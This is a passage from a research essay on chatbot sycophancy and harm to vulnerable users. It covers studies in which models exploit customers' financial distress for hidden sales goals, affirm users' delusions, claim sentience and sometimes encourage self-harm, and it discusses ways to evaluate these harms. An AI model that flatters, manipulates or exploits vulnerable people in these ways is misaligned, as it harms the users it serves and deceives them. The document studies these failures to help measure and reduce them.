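Adapting to users in these ways is still far from singling out a vulnerable few. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared replies to the same question with different user profiles. Most of the sycophancy appeared with most of the profiles, and only 5.5% of cases appeared with a quarter of them or fewer. So personal information seems mainly to make models more agreeable in general. But behaviour aimed at 2% of users would fall within that 5.5%, and the overall figure can't show whether any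 of those cases involved vulnerable people.

Models can use a person's vulnerability against them when instructed to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and a sales goal hidden from the customer. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, the model cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

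To test whether such replies targeted vulnerable customers, the researchers compared pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, which might say that money was tight or that it was not an issue. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble to push the hidden goal. Across the nine open-source models, the goal increased exploitation by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those without money worries.

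This behaviour came from the company's instructions, not from training on feedback. But it shows that many models can already turn a disclosed weakness into a sales argument, so feedback training wouldn't have to teach them how. It also shows that developers can prevent this. GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who said money was tight than those who said it wasn't, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the hidden goal.

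Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were slightly safer than those who said they did. In the open-source models, exploitation rose by 3.4 points less for them, which suggests that distress and money trouble can put people at greater risk than inexperience does. When models exploited a lack of knowledge, they mostly used flattery and appeals to authority. An automated detector trained by Jiang and colleagues was worse at recognising exploitation of these customers than of any other vulnerable group.

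## Which users are harmed, and in what conversations

Premise 3, the last part of the argument still to test, is that harm falls mainly on people who do not notice flattery or manipulation. It is tempting to call these people naive, but that word covers three different groups:

- people who are new to AI and don't know that chatbots tend to agree with their users
- people who know little about the subject under discussion and can't tell when an answer is wrong
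- people in distress, whose illness, grief, isolation or lack of sleep makes it hard to weigh what they read

Some people belong to all three groups, but many belong to only one. The groups also need different kinds of help. A lesson about sycophancy might protect a newcomer, and an expert's second opinion might protect someone asking about a subject they don't understand well. Both may do little for a person who has become convinced that the chatbot is alive.

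### Potential harm in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, in the largest study of where harm might occur. A small model first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and validating a questionable belief as moderate. Confirming a delusion, such as by telling a user "you're right about the government plot", counted as severe.

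The model also rated how vulnerable each user seemed. Severe vulnerability meant an acute crisis or an immediate threat to someone's safety. Anthropic published these approximate rates.

| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
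| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User's vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to have moderate or severe potential for distortion. This supports the idea that harm is concentrated among people in distress, but some of the pattern comes from how the two ratings are defined. A chatbot can confirm a delusion only if the user has one, and a user with a delusion will probably also count as vulnerable. The same model made both ratings from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation could easily have scored high on both.

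The potential for distortion also varied by subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and about 5% of those on society and culture. For software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%. The initial screening may have lowered that figure slightly, though in tests the screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. So someone who uses Claude mainly for programming will seldom see or rate the kind of conversation that puts others at risk.

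Claude distorted users' beliefs mainly through flattery. It validated what users already suspected more often than it invented false information, which was rare. In one group of severe cases, users asked questions such as "am I crazy?" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy against them. These conversations usually escalated as the user built on each confirmation. When users asked Claude to make moral judgements or decisions for them, the conversations more often stayed at the same level.

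All these ratings measure the potential for harm, not whether it occurred. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, about a tenth of the share rated as having moderate or severe potential for it. The true share could be higher, because people who act on bad advice may never return to say so, or lower, because someone who writes "you've opened my eyes" may later change their mind.

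The study also counts conversations rather than people, so one man who has 50 conversations about being followed counts the same as 50 people who have one each. People who choose Claude may also differ from those who choose other chatbots. Sharma and colleagues had no information on users' experience with AI, so we can learn something from their analysis about distress and subject matter but nothing about people new to AI.

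### Counting people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though some people belong to more than one group.

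Most of these people may have been in distress whether or not they used ChatGPT, so the figures show how many people might be at risk, not how many the chatbot has harmed. The figures are also uncertain because the conditions are rare. In a sample of 10,000 users, 0.07% is seven people. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users without these symptoms, about five of those seven would be false alarms.

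Hospital records come closer to measuring harm. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre since December 2022. It found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. The researchers judged that the chatbot had mainly amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had brought on new symptoms in only three, all previously healthy.

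Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only harmless chatbot use. People in a first episode may be especially at risk because neither they nor their families have learned to recognise the illness. But doctors may also be more likely to ask about chatbots during a first episode, which would produce the same pattern.

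The 0.013% is probably too low, since it includes only cases in which a clinician asked or heard about chatbot use and recorded it. It also measures something different from OpenAI's 0.07%, although Bergson and colleagues say the two figures converge. The hospital figure is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose symptoms a chatbot appeared to worsen, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause.

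### What happened in the severe cases

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined the conversations of 19 people who they or their families said had suffered psychological harm. Many came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some had already told their stories to journalists. One had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

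The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots did. A language model then applied the labels to every message. On a test sample, its labels matched those chosen by the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

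More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, although the researchers' definition included summarising what the user had said, which is often harmless. More tellingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Two of the 19 participants account for nearly half of all the messages, so these percentages are more representative of their conversations than of the other participants'.

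When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts about other people, 17% and 33.3%.

The researchers deliberately selected severe cases, so their study can't show how common such cases are. It also can't identify which chatbot behaviour is dangerous, because they kept only logs with signs of delusion and had none from equally heavy users who had come to no harm. If a chatbot also told thousands of novelists who stayed well that their ideas were historic, such praise alone wouldn't explain why these 19 people became ill.

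The logs show that chatbots repeatedly agreed, for months, with people who were losing touch with reality, but they do not establish that the chatbots caused the delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that research had not yet ruled out that users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said. Contradicting a delusion often fails to shift it, so a more candid chatbot might not have prevented every case.

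Newer models appear to do better in the same conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave other models excerpts from 18 harmed users' logs and recorded each model's next reply. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o when it was run again on the same excerpts. The rate in the original replies was 86.2%, but GPT-4o's rerun is a fairer baseline because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly.

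Progress was uneven across companies. The rate was 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. Behaviour was also worse in longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Most votes on public comparison sites follow a single exchange, so voters have little chance of seeing this deterioration.

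### Experienced and technically able users

Many of the people in these severe cases were experienced chatbot users. Ten of the 19 participants in the study of chat logs had exchanged more than 10,000 messages, and the heaviest user averaged about 208 a day for 19 months. For the 11 people whose messages carried dates, the logs covered at least 11 months. Some of this use came after their troubles began, so the logs don't show how experienced they were at that point.

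*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of reports, 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project. Of these, 95 came from people who said a chatbot had harmed them, and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others who knew someone harmed. Just over half of the accounts described delusions. Among the 64 accounts that included how long the person had used chatbots, the median was 12 months. In 42 of the 185 accounts, the person had used a chatbot for most of their waking hours or in repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. Some people may appear in both studies because they drew on the same support group.

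Heavy use could cause the harm, result from it or create more opportunities for it. Someone who sends 200 messages a day receives 40 times as many replies as someone who sends five. Even if experience halved the risk from each reply, the heavy user would face 20 times the daily risk. The severe cases are therefore compatible with premise 1, that experienced people notice more. To find out whether newcomers are at greater risk, researchers would need to compare new and experienced users who spend the same amount of time with a chatbot.

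Technical knowledge doesn't reliably protect people. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and had "a firm understanding of how such technologies work". After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly to look for a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. The chatbot told her that it couldn't replace him, but that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. She entered a psychiatric hospital believing that she could communicate with him.

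She was taking a prescribed stimulant and had previous diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so the chatbot was one of several possible causes. Despite her expertise, she had never used a chatbot before. Three months later she became ill again after another period of poor sleep. By then she was familiar with chatbots and was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her doctors had also stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted the stimulant.

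*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes Anthony Tan, a software developer in Toronto who spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after becoming convinced that he was living in a simulation. Allan Brooks was a corporate recruiter with no history of mental illness. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reports that he spent 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day, talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical formula that he believed could take down the internet.

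In Brooks's case, knowledge of the subject might have helped more than knowledge of AI, because a mathematician could have checked the formula. Nine of the 19 participants in the study of chat logs developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One believed they had found a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. A programmer who knows no physics would be about as likely as anyone else to be misled by such a mistake. This is a more serious form of the problem in Koyuturk and colleagues' ranking experiment, where people who started with more mistakes received worse advice.

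But a main theme in nine of the logs, including two of those with pseudoscientific theories, was that the AI had become sentient. The relevant subject knowledge here is how language models work. It might lead someone to doubt a chatbot's declarations of love, but it didn't stop the medical professional from believing that she could reach her brother through a chatbot.

Mental illness is common in the reports, though the published total understates it. Morrin and colleagues found a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32.4% of the 185 accounts, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about one. Among people reporting their own experience, the figure was 54.7%. The many people with no recorded diagnosis may have been undiagnosed, in distress for some other reason, or well until they began using the chatbot heavily.

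*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* describes a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who updates their beliefs after each chatbot reply. Even this user can become highly confident in a falsehood if the chatbot is sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. The model shows that users can be harmed without faulty reasoning, but it can't show how often this happens to real people.

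### Whether the people harmed had noticed

When the harm is a false belief, premise 3 is true almost by definition, because a person who recognises a belief as false no longer holds it. This is consistent with the favourable ratings from Claude users who had apparently accepted false beliefs. People who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted did notice the harm, but only after sending them.

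Relatives and friends often notice problems that the user can't see. Their reports to the Human Line Project described a loss of insight, meaning the person didn't recognise their illness, in 60.0% of cases, compared with 22.1% of first-hand reports. People without insight are unlikely to report their own cases, and relatives may write mainly about the worst ones, so the gap doesn't measure how much users and those close to them notice about the same person. It does suggest that feedback from users alone will miss some of the most serious harm.

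However, experienced users can also lose insight and fail to notice harm, and some people have continued to spiral after suspecting that a chatbot was flattering them. The evidence supports premise 3 if it means that severe harm is concentrated among people in distress, especially in long and personal conversations. There is little evidence that severe harm is concentrated among people who are new to AI.

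### Age, education and language

Adolescents are among the severe cases. Thirteen of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project concerned people under 18, and 12 of those came from the young people themselves. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a hospital with delusions and hallucinations after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever and hadn't been sleeping, and the hospital investigated physical causes, so the chatbot's role in her illness is unclear.

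These cases don't show whether adolescents are at greater risk than adults, because nobody knows how many adolescents have similar conversations without being harmed. Many could be exposed. Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in which 25% said they had used chatbots for mental health support.

The same sources include few older people. The median age was 35 in the Human Line Project's reports and 27.5 among the 28 hospital patients, the oldest of whom was 66. This could mean that older people are safer, that fewer of them use chatbots heavily, or that their families and doctors attribute the same symptoms to something else.

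None of these studies compares harm by education or fluency in English. Moore and colleagues excluded chat logs that weren't in English, and the Human Line Project's reports came mostly from North America. People with less education or weaker English may well find it harder to check a chatbot's answers. This difficulty is different from being new to chatbots, and the severe cases can't show how much it matters.

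### A small harm to many or a severe harm to few

Severe cases, such as delusions, are the easiest to identify, but they may not account for most of the harm. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, flattery made ordinary adults a little less willing to make amends. Across hundreds of millions of users, an effect like that could cause more or less total harm than the rare delusions, depending on how much worse a delusion is.

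In a million Claude conversations, about 16,700 would have mild potential to distort the user's beliefs, 4,100 moderate and 770 severe. That is about 22 mild cases for every severe one. To use two invented weights, the mild cases matter more in total if a severe case is ten times as bad as a mild one, but the severe cases matter more if it is 100 times as bad.

| Weight given to each mild, moderate and severe case | Share of total from mild cases | Share from moderate cases | Share from severe cases |
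|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 10 | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| 1, 10 and 100 | 12% | 30% | 57% |
| 1, 30 and 1,000 | 2% | 13% | 85% |

The weight given to a conversation should reflect both how bad the harm would be and how likely the conversation is to cause it. Suppose one severe conversation in 100 puts someone in hospital, every mild conversation leaves the user believing a mistaken statistic, and the hospital stay is 5,000 times as bad as the mistaken belief. A severe conversation should then count 50 times as much as a mild one. Researchers could measure the likelihood of each outcome by following users over time. Deciding how much worse a hospital stay is than a mistaken belief requires a moral judgement, and some people would say that no number of mistaken beliefs could outweigh a death.

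How much a severe case counts relative to a mild one can decide which model a company should release. Suppose a new version would produce 1,670 fewer mild cases per million conversations but 50 more severe ones. It would be an improvement only if a severe case counted as less than about 33 mild ones.

The weighting also affects whose conversations need attention. Mild cases are common enough that a random sample of users would include plenty of them. But someone who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 46% chance of finding no severe cases, and would need to read about 3,900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

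A company that averages its users' ratings is still choosing how much each conversation counts, because it gives every rated conversation the same weight, whether the chatbot let a wrong statistic pass or told a frightened man that his family was spying on him.

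## Ways to represent users who do not notice

People who enjoy flattery without recognising it won't report it, so a developer has to find out about the harm another way. There are five main approaches, which a developer could combine. Teaching users to recognise flattery is a separate remedy because it doesn't change the model's training.

| Approach | How it addresses the four-premise argument |
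|---|---|
| Ratings broken down by group | Adds judges who know less about AI (premise 2) |
| Simulated vulnerable users | Shows judges conversations they would never have themselves (premise 4) |
| Specialist judges | Lets judges penalise a reply for what it might do to someone else (premise 4) |
| Measured effects | Shows who comes to harm, whether or not they notice (premises 3 and 4) |
| Automatic detectors | Makes recognition depend less on any one person's skill (premise 1) |

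### Ratings broken down by group

A company can set quotas so that enough of its raters are new to chatbots, score poorly on a factual quiz about AI, or are isolated or unwell. It can then publish each group's approval rate as well as the average. In a random sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 5% of users would supply about 50 raters, and its approval rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 400 raters from that group, the margin would be about 5 points.

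Petrova and colleagues found that people of different ages rank models differently, but how much rankings differ by AI literacy or vulnerability is still unknown.

Adding inexperienced raters could make flattery worse, because a model trained on their approval might flatter more. But a company can publish a group's ratings without training on them. Suppose approval of a new version rises by 12 points among isolated users, who are 5% of the total, and by 1 point among everyone else. The average rises by only about 1.6 points, which looks unremarkable. With separate ratings for isolated users, the company can see the 12-point rise and investigate whether it reflects real comfort or successful flattery.

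Recruiting vulnerable people also exposes them to replies that might hurt them. With approval from a university ethics board, Moore and colleagues avoided this by testing models on past conversations. Software removed names and other identifying details, and eight researchers then read the excerpts to remove any it had missed. The team did not release the longer excerpts because it couldn't reliably anonymise them, so the best evidence on very long conversations is hard to share.

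Vulnerable people can also rate a stranger's conversation, or discuss a minor problem of their own with the model while a researcher checks on them. Rating a stranger's conversation is safer but less informative, since a person may notice when a model flatters a stranger but miss it when the model flatters them. Excluding vulnerable people altogether also has a drawback, because they will then first use the new model after its release, when no researcher is watching. This is a good reason to study mild risks with their consent, but it doesn't justify showing someone in a crisis a reply that researchers expect to do harm.

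### Whose perception counts in EU law

European consumer law has long had to decide whether a sales practice is unfair if most people would see through it. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts normally consider how the practice would affect an average consumer, defined as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This standard is legal rather than statistical, so a judge can apply it without a survey. In the *Compass Banca* case of 2024, the EU's Court of Justice added that even this consumer's decisions may be affected by cognitive biases.

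The directive has a separate test for practices likely to distort the decisions of only a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, the court considers the average member of that group instead. Including "credulity" means that people can qualify for protection because they believe things too readily. A chatbot evaluation based on this principle would report results for each foreseeable vulnerable group, and a good result for the average user would not offset a bad one for any group.

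Companies can often foresee more than they admit. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) describes how the American retailer Target predicted from customers' shopping which ones were pregnant and sent them advertising for products such as nappies. A company whose chatbot has stored details of a user's bereavement and nightly conversations has at least as much information to base predictions on.

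Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, vulnerability can depend on circumstances, and the benchmark for a highly personalised practice can be the single person who received it. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and the directive covers only commercial practices. The Commission counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so flattery that keeps a lonely man talking might fall under the directive. Telling him that he owes his sister no apology probably wouldn't, unless it also served to keep him as a customer.

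The EU's AI Act goes beyond commercial decisions. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, which matters because training on feedback can teach a model to exploit people without anyone at the company intending it.

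The list of vulnerabilities is narrow, though. The Commission said in its 2025 guidelines that loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation because anyone can experience it, although the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques might apply. Inexperience with AI isn't on the list either. The older directive may therefore protect people new to AI best, if a court accepted that they belonged to an identifiable group of credulous consumers.

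### Simulated vulnerable users

A developer can have a language model play a vulnerable person in a long conversation with a chatbot, and have another model grade the chatbot's replies. This puts nobody at risk, and the developer can repeat it thousands of times. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes an early benchmark with 16 scripted cases of 12 turns each. In newer tests, the simulated person reacts to what the chatbot says.

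In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 characters from 40 reports of real cases and ran 4,200 conversations with six models. Each character came in two versions. Both became more and more distressed until they disclosed thoughts of harming themselves or others, but only one held a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was conscious.

When the character was distressed but not delusional, fewer than 6% of each model's replies had problems on the measure of confirming delusions. When the character was delusional, the rate stayed below 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, but reached 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for the three smaller models. The models recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the delusional character to help. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before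 replying made it safer only when there was no delusion, so a company that tested this remedy only on distressed users without delusions would have thought it worked.

Simulations can also show how a chatbot responds when a user persists. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 12 clinicians write 106 scenarios about teenagers, then ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. At key points they copied a conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager accepted a refusal in one copy and pushed back in another. Pushing back raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and drug misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points.

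Mock and colleagues also tried telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructing them to put safety first and discourage emotional dependence. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, one of the most dangerous problems, stayed at 52%.

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on real people. They gave a model five posts by each of 1,166 Reddit users who often wrote in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and had it imitate each person for 34 turns of conversation. Delusion-related language increased as these conversations went on, but not in conversations with imitations of similar users who had never posted in mental health forums.

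However, both speakers were language models, so the increase may reflect how models continue a strange conversation more than how a person would. The researchers make no clinical claims, and they measured delusional language with a classifier trained to recognise posts from the same kinds of forums, one of which is about excessive daydreaming.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated patients tend to be textbook cases. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real people who had the same total score on symptom questionnaires. Real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models' answers. At high scores on a depression questionnaire, the simulated patients reported all eight main symptoms in at least 99% of responses, compared with 47% to 62% for real people. Uninjured students told to fake the effects of an injury answered much more like genuine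 patients than the models did.

Other simulated users are too articulate or too easy to deal with. In tests of search tools, *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and that changing the prompt didn't make them behave realistically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found simulated customers so polite and forthcoming that they created an "easy mode". Customer-service systems succeeded in up to 77.8% of cases with simulated customers and 63.6% with people. A simulated user who volunteers everything could make a chatbot look safer than it is, since a real person at risk may mention the danger once, in passing.

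The error can also go the other way, with simulated users seeming less at risk than researchers intended. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how suicidal some simulated users seemed, and 71.6% of their 208 ratings matched the intended level. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinicians rated the risk lower than intended. If a chatbot missed the risk in those conversations, the simulated users may have shown few signs of it.

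A simulated patient needs to do more than convince professionals. Mental health professionals rated the simulated patients in *SimAI* (2026) highly for realism, but the paper cautions that this doesn't show that the patients' behaviour arises in the same way as a real person's.

These differences matter most when a company wants to know how common a failure is, and less when it only wants to find failures. If a chatbot tells a simulated teenager to stop taking prescribed medication, the company has found a fault even if no real teenager writes quite like that. More realistic material can also reduce the differences. *The Average Patient* found that half to two-thirds of the natural variation returned when the model was given a real person's pattern of symptoms and only had to put them into words.

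Replaying real conversations, as Moore and colleagues did, avoids the need to invent users. But the person's messages respond to what the original chatbot said, so a replay can't show whether a better reply would have changed the person's mind. A simulated user can respond to the better reply, though perhaps not as a real person would. A company can use both methods and focus most on failures that appear in both.

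### Specialists as judges

Clinicians know how a reply could affect someone with a condition that most raters have never encountered. In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 replies from different models and found that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

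Other studies have found both higher and lower agreement. On all the scales in this table except the percentages, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means roughly what chance would produce.

| Judges | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three psychiatrists | 360 replies, on eight general qualities | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| 27 clinicians | How concerning individual replies were | 0.31 |
| Clinicians in an early trial of the VERA-MH suicide-risk test | How well the chatbot handled the risk | 36% to 48% of ratings matched |
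| Six clinicians in a later trial of VERA-MH | How well the chatbot handled the risk | 0.77 |
| Five trained annotators in Aquilina and colleagues' study | Whether the chatbot confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or directed the user to help | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| The same five annotators | How empathetic the reply was | 0.27 to 0.49 |

The first two results come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) and *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). The early VERA-MH trial comes from the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025). The studies used different statistics, so small differences between their results mean little. But judges seem to agree far more about whether a reply did something specific than about how good it was. Identifying flattery often requires the second kind of judgement, because someone has to decide how much warmth was warranted.

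Averaging several judges' ratings makes the result more reliable. If one clinician's ratings have a reliability of 0.31, the average of nine clinicians' ratings has a reliability of about 0.80. If one clinician's reliability is only 0.09, reaching 0.80 would take 41 clinicians. But averaging is appropriate only if the disagreement is mostly noise. The three psychiatrists disagreed consistently because each had a coherent view of what good care requires, and the average of their views might be a standard that none of them would accept.

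A company can reduce disagreement by asking clinicians narrower questions, such as "Did the chatbot suggest contacting someone the user trusts?" But someone still has to choose the questions, and the clinicians might disagree about those too. It would be more honest to publish each clinician's verdict along with the average, and to investigate any reply that even one of them considered dangerous.

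Judges also need time. A rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) first thought that ChatGPT was reinforcing a delusion because its language was so elaborate, but found on rereading that ChatGPT kept repeating the same content. Specialists can't read every conversation that carefully, so companies use AI judges to extend the specialists' work. In the early VERA-MH trial, the AI judge gave the top rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians. A later system for auditing chatbots did better, and its scores for whole conversations had an agreement of 0.73 with a psychiatrist's. But psychiatrists can differ a lot, so agreement with one doesn't show that others would accept the scores.

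### Measuring effects and later regret

A company can also compare what happens to people who use different versions of a chatbot. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. For three weeks, those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day and then rated the conversation.

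People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the neutral one. Yet over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A company that looked only at the ratings of each conversation would have missed this difference. It was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. Participants didn't spend less time with other people.

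The choice of measure and comparison can determine whether a harm shows up. In another study, of 1,099 people, the same researchers found that people didn't blame the other person in a conflict more after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues, who compared flattery with criticism and asked a different question, had found that flattered people felt more in the right.

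Labelling transcripts cannot replace asking people. *The Dynamics of Delusion* cautions that its labels describe the content of messages, not a person's conviction, distress or clinical state. Someone may type "you're right" while still having doubts, or may still be convinced after they stop typing.

A company could ask a random sample of users to rate a conversation again a month later and say whether they regret anything they did because of it. This would capture regret that users didn't yet feel when they gave an immediate thumbs-up.

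Regret is an imperfect measure, because people sometimes regret following sound advice that turned out badly. Random assignment largely solves this problem, since bad luck should be about equally common with either version. A harder problem is that people who still believe something false see nothing to regret. To detect that harm, researchers would have to check people's beliefs against the facts or, with permission, ask a relative or friend.

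Delayed ratings are also slow, and a model writes far too many answers during training for a company to wait a month for a rating of each. The company could still use delayed ratings to decide whether to release a version, or to check whether people later regret the replies its reward model scores highly.

### Automatic detectors

Software that could recognise harmful flattery would not depend on users noticing it. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect one form of it, in which a model reverses its advice to suit the user. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, repeating each question 30 times. If a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, they asked again in a new conversation, this time as a user who preferred the opposite answer. They counted replies that took the user's side as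 sycophantic. The rate ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B.

Some of these labels are doubtful. A model that originally answered "good" 24 times out of 30 would sometimes answer "bad" whatever the user preferred. A user's preference can also be a legitimate reason to change personal advice, and reversals were most common for education, relationships and work, where what a person wants often matters.

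The detectors saw only the chatbot's reply, not the user's message. The best one was right 64.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Replies from GPT-5.6 Luna were almost impossible to classify. Two general-purpose language models that judged the replies without special training did little better than chance.

New models are another difficulty because each seems to give in differently. Jiang and colleagues measured how well a detector separated the two kinds of reply, on a scale where 50% is chance. A detector trained on one company's models scored 66.7% on other replies from those models but 59.5% on replies from other companies' models.

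A detector trained on nine open-source models together scored 79.5% on OpenAI's models. This is surprising because detectors trained on OpenAI's own models had scored 65.0% at best. Extra training data and differences between the two tests could each explain some of the gain. The researchers' method for handling unfamiliar models, which they call a first step, added only about 1 point.

If 100 out of 1,000 replies are sycophantic and a detector correctly classifies 65% of both the sycophantic and the fair replies, it will flag 65 sycophantic replies and 315 fair ones, so only about 17% of its warnings will be right. Users who saw these warnings would mostly learn to distrust good advice. A reviewer who read the flagged replies would find about 17 sycophantic ones in every 100, compared with 10 in a random sample, a modest but useful improvement. The detector also wasn't designed to recognise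 empty praise or emotional validation, so it might miss the birthday reply.

A detector might do better on false claims if it considers them outside the conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, reports a small experiment with simulated users. Models affirmed delusional claims in conversation but correctly criticised the same claims when shown them separately. A company could have a fresh copy of a model check what the chatbot has endorsed. This works only if the claim can be judged on its own. In the birthday example, whether the man really showed self-awareness depends on what else he has said and done.

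### An illustrative evaluation

The following illustrative design for testing a new version of a chatbot combines the strongest parts of these approaches. All the results are invented.

The company recruits 3,200 adults, 800 in each of four groups: regular chatbot users who do well on a factual quiz about AI, regular users who do badly on it, people new to chatbots, and people who are lonely, recently bereaved or recovering from depression but not in crisis. Half of each group gets the current version of the chatbot and half gets the new one. For three weeks, they discuss minor personal problems with the chatbot every other day and rate each conversation.

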